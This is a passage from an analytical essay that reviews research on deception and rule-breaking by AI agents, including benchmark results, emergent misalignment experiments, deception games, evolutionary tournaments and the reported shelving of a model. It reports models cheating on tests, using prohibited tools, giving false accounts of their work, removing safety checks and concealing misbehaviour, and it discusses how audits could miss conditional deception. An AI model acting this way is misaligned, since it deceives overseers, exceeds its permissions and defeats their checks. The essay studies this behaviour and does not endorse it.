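|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |

This is rule-breaking, not deception, since the researchers didn't measure whether agents hid what they had done. The rule-breaking wasn't a misunderstanding, because when the researchers asked, the models answered in over 99 per cent of scenarios that they were not allowed to use the tool.

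Misuse looks like a fallback, because in the runs that ended in it, agents had tried the safe tool about three times on average before switching. But comparing the first and final scores exaggerates the effect of pressure, because the final score counts misuse at any point in 13 rounds, while the first covers only one. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had a constant 3.7 per cent chance of misuse in each round, it would reach 39 per cent by the end without any effect of pressure. Its actual score was twice that. By the same calculation, o3 would reach 25 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 would reach 38 per cent, well above their actual scores.

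The calculation is crude because it treats the rounds as independent, and an agent that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. Sehwag and colleagues also found that much of the misuse came right after a pressure message, so pressure probably had some effect, but their main comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of repeated failure. To measure the effect of failure, they would need a version in which the safe tool sometimes worked.

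In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written description of what the program should do. They instructed agents to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong. Agents could pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures how often they cheated.

On 349 tasks from real software projects, with tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent. When the researchers instead changed a single expected answer in each task, GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time. On shorter, self-contained programming problems with one changed answer, it cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time.

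Letting agents submit again after learning which tests they had failed raised the average cheating rate modestly, from 33 to 38 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail, which would make cheating a fallback. But more attempts also give agents more chances to cheat, as in PropensityBench.

Letting agents flag a faulty task for a human and stop had a larger effect. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The switchpoint calculation suggests why this option, which a small male fish lacks, might help. If deception is worth 0.2 and honest work has no chance of success, deception is the better choice. If the agent can instead stop and receive 0.3 for reporting the problem, reporting is better.

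The wording of the instructions mattered even more. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under one set of instructions and 1 per cent under the strictest set, although it had no chance of passing honestly under either. Cheating therefore depends heavily on conditions, but an agent's chance of succeeding honestly is only one of them, and apparently not always the most important.

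### Do harder tasks produce more deception?

Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original coding task was, the more often models cheated on its impossible version. We might have expected agents to cheat more on difficult tasks.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports a similar pattern in specification gaming, which means scoring well through actions that the developers or users didn't intend. In two of the paper's eight settings, agents worked on programming problems that each included one incorrect test. One setting used easy problems and the other used hard ones. The setting with easy problems was among the three with the most gaming on average, but the one with hard problems was not.

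Neither experiment tests fallback deception, though the results seem to count against it. An honest agent couldn't pass every test on any problem, easy or hard, so p was zero throughout. The chance that cheating would work, d, probably did change. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent may need to understand a complex program even to take a shortcut through it. A fair test would make honest work gradually harder while keeping the shortcut equally easy.

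METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is weak evidence in the other direction. METR estimates how long a task would take a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate for this model was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of its informative long tasks.

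So the model apparently cheated in every usable run of those tasks. That would fit cheating as a fallback when it couldn't finish the work honestly. But METR doesn't give cheating rates by task length, and long tasks may offer more opportunities to cheat. The very high deception rates on long tasks in DecepEval have the same problem, because those tasks required agents to correct their earlier statements as new information arrived and so differed from the shorter tasks in more than difficulty.

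A sales task in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study comes closer to fallback deception. On the last day of the quarter, an agent has to record its confirmed sales, but it has too few to meet its quota unless it includes an invalid one, such as a sale a colleague made. This was also among the three settings with the most gaming. An agent that logs an invalid sale creates a false record, although it might have misunderstood which sales were valid. Again, a version with a quota the agent could meet honestly would show how much the shortfall mattered.

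### Losing to a rival

An animal's status usually depends on its rivals, so the closest parallel would be an agent that is losing a contest. There is little evidence about such agents. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bondarenko and others as showing that models exploit their instructions in chess, but they call it a toy setting. Chess would suit a proper test because researchers could start the same model from winning, equal and losing positions and compare how often it broke the rules. An illegal move would be cheating, but it would count as deception only if the agent misrepresented what it had done.

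*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports on a game in which agents share natural resources and can attack one another. Before each turn, they declare what they will do. 44 per cent of the declarations were false when the agents had no permission to lie, and 65 per cent were false when they had it. The pattern was similar whether the game began with plentiful or scarcer resources.

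Comparing poorer games with richer ones doesn't show what happens when one agent falls behind, because all the agents in a game started with the same pool of resources. We might still have expected more lying in the poorer games if scarcity made agents desperate. False declarations are also ambiguous, because some agents announced peace and then attacked, others threatened an attack that never came, and any of them might have changed its plan between turns.

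Competition may encourage deception even when nobody is losing. In simulated bidding contests, *Evolving Deception* (2026) found deception rates above 84 per cent when the instructions didn't mention deception. Agents that deceive this often by default are hardly using deception only as a fallback for when honesty fails. Explicit permission to deceive made the agents' statements more deceptive but didn't improve their win rates, so the extra lies did not raise d in the calculation.

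In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The audiences compared messages in pairs, and the researchers trained each model on the messages the audiences chose. The models still had instructions to be truthful.

False or misleading content usually became more common after training, though from a low base. In the most striking result, disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's social media posts. The same training method reduced Llama's disinformation on the same task from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. In sales, one method raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent while barely improving its success with customers.

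The abstract makes the trade-off look more clear-cut than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Its election figures combine results from different models.

El and Zou's experiment tests the effect of selection for success, which corresponds to fitness, not the effect of a losing position. Neither competitor started at a disadvantage, and the researchers didn't compare messages from agents that were ahead with those from agents that were behind. The experiment also measures false content more directly than deception. The models were given the product descriptions and news stories, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for false statements, but models of this size can still make mistakes.

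### Are less capable models more deceptive?

Ren and colleagues compared the accuracy and honesty of 27 models with the amount of computation used to train them, a rough measure of capability. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest (the rank correlation between computation and honesty was −0.60). Among the models they tested more closely, Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 per cent, so developers' choices probably matter too.

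Two features of the test may make capable models look worse. First, a model counts as lying only if it answers the neutral questions consistently, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models did so more often. Smaller models may therefore have had fewer chances to be counted as lying. Second, some prompts ask for falsehoods outright. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of prompt in the benchmark, including requests to continue a false draft and to write misinformation. A capable model may score badly on these because it follows instructions well. Writing a false press statement on request counts as dishonest by this measure, but it isn't a fallback. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before.

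PropensityBench found almost no relation between capability and misuse of the prohibited tool. Sehwag and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.10, but they describe it in one place as between capability and safety and in another as between capability and misuse, so its direction is unclear. With only 12 models, the result is also compatible with a moderate relation in either direction.

DecepEval covers newer models and lets us compare models from the same developer. These are the deception rates when the models had an inducement to deceive, with the lighter model first in each pair.

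| Models | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 / Claude Opus 5 | 67% / 36% | 28% / 64% | 97% / 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra / GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% / 37% | 27% / 32% | 85% / 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash / DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% / 81% | 44% / 22% | 99% / 99% |

The stronger Claude and GPT models deceived less in tool use and on long tasks, but more in coding. The DeepSeek models didn't show this pattern. Across all nine models, Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally deceived less in tool use and had a weak tendency to deceive more in coding. On long tasks, many deception rates were close to 100 per cent, which left little room to see any effect of capability.

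One possible explanation is that in tool use, skill mainly improves honest work, while in coding it also makes the tests easier to exploit. The calculation with p and d allows both outcomes. But deception varied widely among models with similar coding skill, with Claude models deceiving more than GPT models, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

Training that improves reasoning also seems to increase cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, in four pairs. The later model gamed its instructions more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms. The increase averaged 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. In some complicated settings, the earlier models made too little progress to cheat. However, training may have both made the later models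 more capable and taught them to cheat, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability.

Letting a model reason more had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both levels gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of them. In the sales task, more reasoning made Claude models less likely to record invalid sales, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely.

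GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of a strong model that cheats. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, but warns that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating and fabrication in its own documentation.

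METR separately noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, which is closer to deception, but did not report how often. On DecepEval's long tasks with an inducement, the same model had a deception rate of 48 per cent, the lowest of the nine models. A model can therefore cheat unusually often on one set of tasks and deceive less than other models on another.

The evidence does not support a general rule that less capable models deceive more. Support for that idea is strongest when models report tool results and weakest in coding, where stronger models may be better able to cheat. Coho salmon show a similar pattern to the one suggested for coding, since the fastest-growing juveniles become jacks, the males that sneak fertilizations. Models may plausibly deceive more when tasks are harder or when they are losing, but this is largely untested because experiments have usually made honest success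 impossible instead of gradually less likely.

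## Can deception become a lasting type among AI agents?

Deception would be a lasting type among AI agents if some models tended to deceive in many situations, their copies or successors had the same tendency, and these models kept their share of the work when competing with honest ones. Satellite ruffs meet the equivalent conditions, since they don't become territorial, they inherit their type, and they have long coexisted with independents.

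AI models are easy to copy exactly, because every copy has the same weights. It is much less clear whether any model deceives consistently enough to count as a type, or whether such a model would keep its place in the market.

### Few models deceive everywhere

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of agents made public commitments and then chose their moves in six games. All three models tested broke few commitments in some games and nearly all in others. GPT-5.2, for example, broke its commitment in 96.7 per cent of trials of the Diner's Dilemma, where diners split the bill and each gains by ordering an expensive meal. It did so in only 15.3 per cent of trials of a weakest-link game, where everyone's payoff depends on the smallest contribution. The difference probably reflects the incentives, because an agent that secretly contributes less in a weakest-link game usually hurts itself as well.

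Lying rates can be steadier when only group size changes. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the overall rates differed by less than 3.3 percentage points between groups of three agents and groups of five.

Consistently honest agents may be easier to find than consistently deceptive ones. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* covers customer service conversations in eight kinds of business. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never deceived customers in most of them, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B deceived customers in far more of them.

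But GLM-5.2 was far less honest in a game from *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026). Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent scores 2 points for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing with one other agent, 0 in a more crowded food room and −1 in the death room. One agent privately learns which room is the death room. It is told that this knowledge is secret and that it should maximise its score, but it isn't told to deceive.

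GLM-5.2 deceived the other agents in 78 per cent of its 49 runs. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The rates varied almost as much within companies as between them. Anthropic's three models ranged from 59 to 100 per cent, and OpenAI's three from 6 to 90.

Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, to include staying silent or endorsing a plan that sends another agent to the death room. Grok 4.6 did one or the other in 69 per cent of its runs. Silence alone wouldn't count as deception under Searcy and Nowicki's definition, but proposing the death room to another agent, as Claude Opus 5 did in 90 per cent of its runs, would probably count.

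These differences would be better evidence of types if they held across tasks, but some reverse. In this game, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6 per cent. On DecepEval's long tasks with an inducement to deceive, Terra deceived in 85 per cent of runs and Sol in 48 per cent.

Agents can also behave differently within a single incident. METR reported in August 2026 that only some of the OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. If the agents all had the same weights, an inherited difference cannot explain which ones joined.

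### How narrow training can have broad effects

Even if today's models deceive mainly in response to circumstances, training could give a model a more general tendency to deceive. The clearest precedent is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

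Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the different sets of answers, then tested each copy with 44 questions on other topics.

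The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Those trained on incorrect answers often showed malicious intent or recommended something illegal or unethical. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues also made o3-mini broadly misaligned without giving it detailed examples of bad answers. They trained it by reinforcement learning, using only a score that was higher for wrong answers. Training data that is only partly bad can also cause misalignment. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25 per cent of the health answers it was trained on were incorrect, or when 75 per cent of the code was insecure.

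To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the features before and after training and found one that consistently became more active in the misaligned copies. They called it the "toxic persona" feature because it normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they suppressed it in the misaligned copies, those copies behaved better, so the feature probably helps cause the misalignment.

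Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. Training it on bad advice then strengthens the characters that would give such advice. These characters also behave badly in other ways, which may be how a narrow habit becomes a general disposition.

However, the 44 questions mainly tested for malice and for illegal or unethical advice, not for deception. A model can openly give dangerous advice, such as recommending a bank robbery, without deceiving anyone.

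### From cheating on tests to deceiving users

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring deception when they studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader. They compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained on the same kinds of programming problems. One copy had a weak grader that failed to notice when it tampered with the tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80 per cent of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat. They also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating.

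None of these models gave malicious answers to the 44 questions. But both cheating models were substantially more likely than their honest counterparts to confidently answer questions that required a tool they didn't have. They were also more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. The cheating version of GPT-4o invented more facts about events after its training data ended, but the cheating o3-mini did not.

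In the o3-mini copies, confident answers given without the necessary tool became more common during training under the weak grader and less common under the strict one. This is good evidence that rewarding the cheating caused the change, but weaker evidence of deception, because the test measured only whether the model answered confidently, which it could do by mistake.

Training can probably turn a situational tactic into a wider tendency, but that tendency may still depend on circumstances. Training could lower a model's threshold for deception, much as some salmon families seem to inherit a low threshold for maturing early. The model would then deceive in more situations, but not in all of them. Researchers could check whether circumstances still matter by testing the cheating models on tasks where honest work is easy and deception brings no benefit.

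Training a model to have an unpleasant personality also has a limited effect on how often it lies. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained to be narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian. On a separate task, deceptive lies rose from 34 per cent of opportunities to an average of 48 per cent. The narcissistic models lied most, at 54 per cent, even though manipulation is more central to Machiavellianism.

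### How easily further training removes the tendency

Wang and colleagues further trained the copy of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code, this time on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to reduce its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the score to 0.5 per cent.

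On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained more common after retraining than in the original model. The copy retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the copy retrained on secure code, so its general tendency to misbehave had faded more than the coding habit that caused it.

Casey and colleagues tested two ways of making a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest in their game. Without either, it deceived in 86 per cent of runs. They first shifted the model's internal activity, while it was running, in a direction associated with honesty. As they strengthened the shift, the deception rate fell to 67, 35, 4 and finally 0 per cent. Separately, extra training on honest answers reduced the rate to 6 per cent. One of the team had helped develop both methods in earlier work with different tests of honesty, so the improvement wasn't specific to this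 game.

A male ruff or isopod keeps his type for life, but developers can change a model's disposition by retraining it. They have to notice the problem first, and until then every copy of the model has it. Internal features may give an earlier warning than behavioural tests. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before the model had given any misaligned answers in the tests.

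### What successors inherit

A new model may inherit only some of its predecessor's tendencies. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes several ways in which later AI systems can resemble earlier ones. A developer may modify an existing system, reuse its training data and training environment, or copy the design of a successful rival. AI systems may also produce training data for their successors or imitate one another.

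A deceptive tendency could therefore recur even if no weights pass from one model to the next. If a company kept using a grader that rewarded cheating, each new model might learn to cheat from scratch. The models would be alike because they had trained under the same conditions, so models trained after the company fixed the grader should not share the tendency. An inherited animal type, by contrast, should reappear even when the young grow up in a different environment.

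### Tournaments in which models reproduce

A deceptive type also has to compete successfully with honest rivals. The closest experiments use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. The players exchange no messages, so defecting is exploitation rather than deception.

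In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which higher-scoring players gained copies and lower-scoring ones lost them. Most tournaments began with two copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and ten well-known rules for playing the game.

When each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round, Gemini and GPT-4o mini both cooperated in more than 85 per cent of their moves and survived. When the chance was 75 per cent, opponents had little time to retaliate. Gemini cooperated in only 2 per cent of its moves and at its peak held 17 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves and had died out by the third phase.

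Payne and Alloui-Cros describe these differences as lasting "strategic fingerprints", but Gemini, the model that spread, cooperated when matches were likely to be long and defected when they were likely to be short. This result favours a flexible rule over a type that keeps to one tactic.

The only other survivor of that tournament was a rule that defects first and then copies its opponent's last move. In a population of defectors, it behaves almost exactly like Gemini and earns almost the same score. The two could coexist for a while because selection had little difference to act on, so their coexistence isn't evidence of negative frequency dependence.

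Rounding may also have made some of the tournaments look stable. When the chance of ending was 25 per cent, the numbers of the newer models and their rivals never changed. But because the number of copies was rounded, a player with two copies gained a third copy only if it scored about 12 per cent above the average, so smaller advantages had no effect. The researchers also ran each condition only once, with small models that are now old.

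In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the same game. Groups of 12 players then competed. At each step, a copy of one player, usually a high-scoring one, replaced a player chosen at random. A run ended when all 12 players had the same attitude. They repeated each contest 100 times.

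These are the percentages of runs in which the aggressive players took over, using the researchers' simplest instructions.

| Aggressive players at the start | Expected by chance | GPT-4o strategies | Claude 3.5 Sonnet strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 14% | 4% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 66% | 36% |

With GPT-4o's strategies, aggressive players did better relative to cooperative ones when aggression was common. Against an aggressive opponent, aggressive players averaged 1.81 points a round and cooperative players 1.55. Against a cooperative opponent, the averages were 2.09 for aggressive players and 3.00 for cooperative ones. If these were the only two attitudes, aggression would be the better choice when more than about 78 per cent of opponents were aggressive.

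An aggressive type tends to die out when it is rare and take over when it is common enough. This is the opposite of what keeps sneakers and guarding males together. The experiment couldn't have shown a lasting mixture anyway, because each run continued until only one attitude remained.

Aggression usually won more often when Willis and colleagues gave each move a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. They suggest that a player may be slower to retaliate when an opponent's defection could be an accident. Deceptive agents might benefit similarly if customers struggled to tell a false report from an honest mistake.

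### When honest and deceptive agents could coexist

For a mixture to last, deception must become less profitable as it becomes more common. Suppose an honest agent earns 1 for each job. A deceptive agent earns 1.5 if nobody checks its work and 0 if somebody does. Suppose also that the chance of a check equals the share of deceptive agents, x, because customers become more careful as they encounter more deception. A deceptive agent then earns an average of

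1.5(1 − x).

Deceptive agents average 1, the same as honest agents, when they make up one third of the population. If 10 per cent of agents are deceptive, they average 1.35 and their share grows. If half are deceptive, they average 0.75 and their share shrinks. The share of deceptive agents therefore settles at one third.

The result depends heavily on how people respond to deception.

| What changes | Share of deceptive agents in the long run |
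|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| A deceptive agent loses 1 when someone checks it, instead of earning 0 | 20% |
| An honest agent loses 0.3 whenever someone checks it | 42% |
| The chance of a check is only half the share of deceptive agents | 67% |
| The chance of a check is always 20% | 100% |
| The chance of a check is always 40% | 0% |

If the chance of a check is constant, either honest or deceptive agents eventually replace the other kind. For both to last, customers or auditors have to check more as deception spreads and less as it declines.

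Even then, a stable share of one third wouldn't show that there were two types of agent. As with the isopods, the same share could arise if every agent followed one rule and deceived in a third of its jobs.

### How buyers and auditors might respond

Casey and colleagues provide some evidence about scrutiny by other AI agents, though not by human buyers. In a second version of the game, they told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without saying which agent it was. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate dropped from 90 per cent to zero and Claude Opus 5's from 100 to 18. In the transcripts, the other agents appear to have pressed the informed one to reveal itself.

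Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived at high rates. Grok made a false statement about a room or its own knowledge in 28 of its 49 runs. Almost all such statements in the experiment were agents denying that they knew which room was the death room. These two models are better candidates for a lasting type than the other six, but a single game isn't enough to establish that either of them is one.

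The six models that changed their behaviour kept the same weights, so their behaviour was conditional. The experiment doesn't show whether customers would abandon deceptive models and so change the models' shares.

Deception also brought little advantage in the original game. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91 per cent of runs, and about as often when it was honest as when it was deceptive, partly because the other agents often doubted honest warnings. Agents that voiced doubts entered the death room 44 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those that didn't.

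Qwen3.6-27B did worse when it was honest and the other agents believed it. After the strongest adjustment to its internal activity, Qwen stopped deceiving and no other agent entered the death room, but the share of runs in which Qwen got a food room to itself fell from 80 to 27 per cent. If all four agents avoid the death room, at least two of them must share a food room. Qwen also responded more slowly than its rivals, which may have contributed to the drop.

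Human auditors have an advantage over a nest-guarding fish, because what they learn about one copy of a model may apply to all the others. Suppose auditors check a random 1 per cent of a model's jobs, always recognise deception, and withdraw the model if they find any. Over 1,000 jobs, a model that deceives in every job will almost certainly be caught, but one that deceives in only ten has a 90 per cent chance of going undetected.

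Audits like these would remove a model that always deceives much sooner than one that deceives only occasionally. A model that could also tell when auditors were watching would be even harder to catch. Auditing might therefore favour conditional deception over a fixed deceptive type.

Testing before release makes it even harder for a deceptive type to become established. In the illustration, deceptive agents spread at first because they are rare and few people are checking. If a developer tests every new model before release, being rare doesn't protect a deceptive one. Rarity still protects deceptive models if the tests miss the deception or some developers don't run them.

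### Does competition favour deceptive AI?

Hendrycks thinks competition will overcome such safeguards. He expects companies to let AI systems make more and more decisions, because companies that do will work faster and more cheaply than those that don't. As the systems prove reliable, companies will reduce oversight to save money. Some will loosen the rules their systems follow, for example by replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". A system with looser rules has more options, so Hendrycks expects such systems to outperform stricter ones and more companies to copy them.

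Hendrycks argues that natural selection needs only variation between systems, some resemblance between earlier and later systems, and differences in how quickly they spread. AI systems probably meet these conditions. But the conditions apply equally to honesty, so we can't tell from them which trait will spread. Hendrycks notes that a system may spread either because it is useful or because it only appears useful. Which kind spreads more depends on how often buyers can tell them apart.

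Another reply is that developers choose which models to keep, as breeders choose which animals to breed. They can reject a deceptive model even if it would sell well, whereas under natural selection a sneaker male's tactic can persist as long as he reproduces successfully, even though it harms other males.

Hendrycks anticipates this reply, arguing that even if some developers build safe systems, others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them. He allows that unprecedented coordination between companies and countries could prevent this, and proposes regulation and constraints on AI systems' behaviour. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how much business a careful developer would lose to a careless one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences. False content usually increased but sometimes fell, so the study offers only mixed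 support for his argument.

Even if Hendrycks is right about competition, his argument doesn't predict a fixed deceptive type. He writes that a system able to break the law might not do so often, and would gain its advantage when it could avoid being caught. Such a system follows a conditional strategy. If every successful system followed it, deception could persist without a lasting division between honest and deceptive models.

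### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, internal tests found more deception than in earlier models. The model gave testers false accounts of what it had and hadn't done, and used outside tools and services without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

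OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear example of a developer selecting against deception before a model had any customers. OpenAI made the decision despite competition. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a new model on the day the cancellation became public.

But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on attacks by AI agents. A developer under less pressure might have released a similar model. OpenAI may also have worried that customers would dislike an agent that exceeded its instructions, so the decision doesn't show that it would reject a deceptive model that customers liked.

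The case also suggests why deception can be hard to select against. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted limits while still letting it work through obstacles. If the same training makes a model both more persistent and more willing to exceed its limits, developers who select for persistence may also be selecting for that willingness.

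OpenAI plans to keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate what went wrong, and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. If the deception came from training that OpenAI added to the base model, changing that training may remove it, but later versions could inherit deception that came from the base model itself.

The contrast between strict and weak graders in the o3-mini experiment suggests that rewarding correct behaviour will work only as well as the graders can recognise it. A grader that caught false reports only in obvious tests might produce a model that deceived only when it detected no sign of a check. OpenAI would then need to test the model without giving it any such sign.
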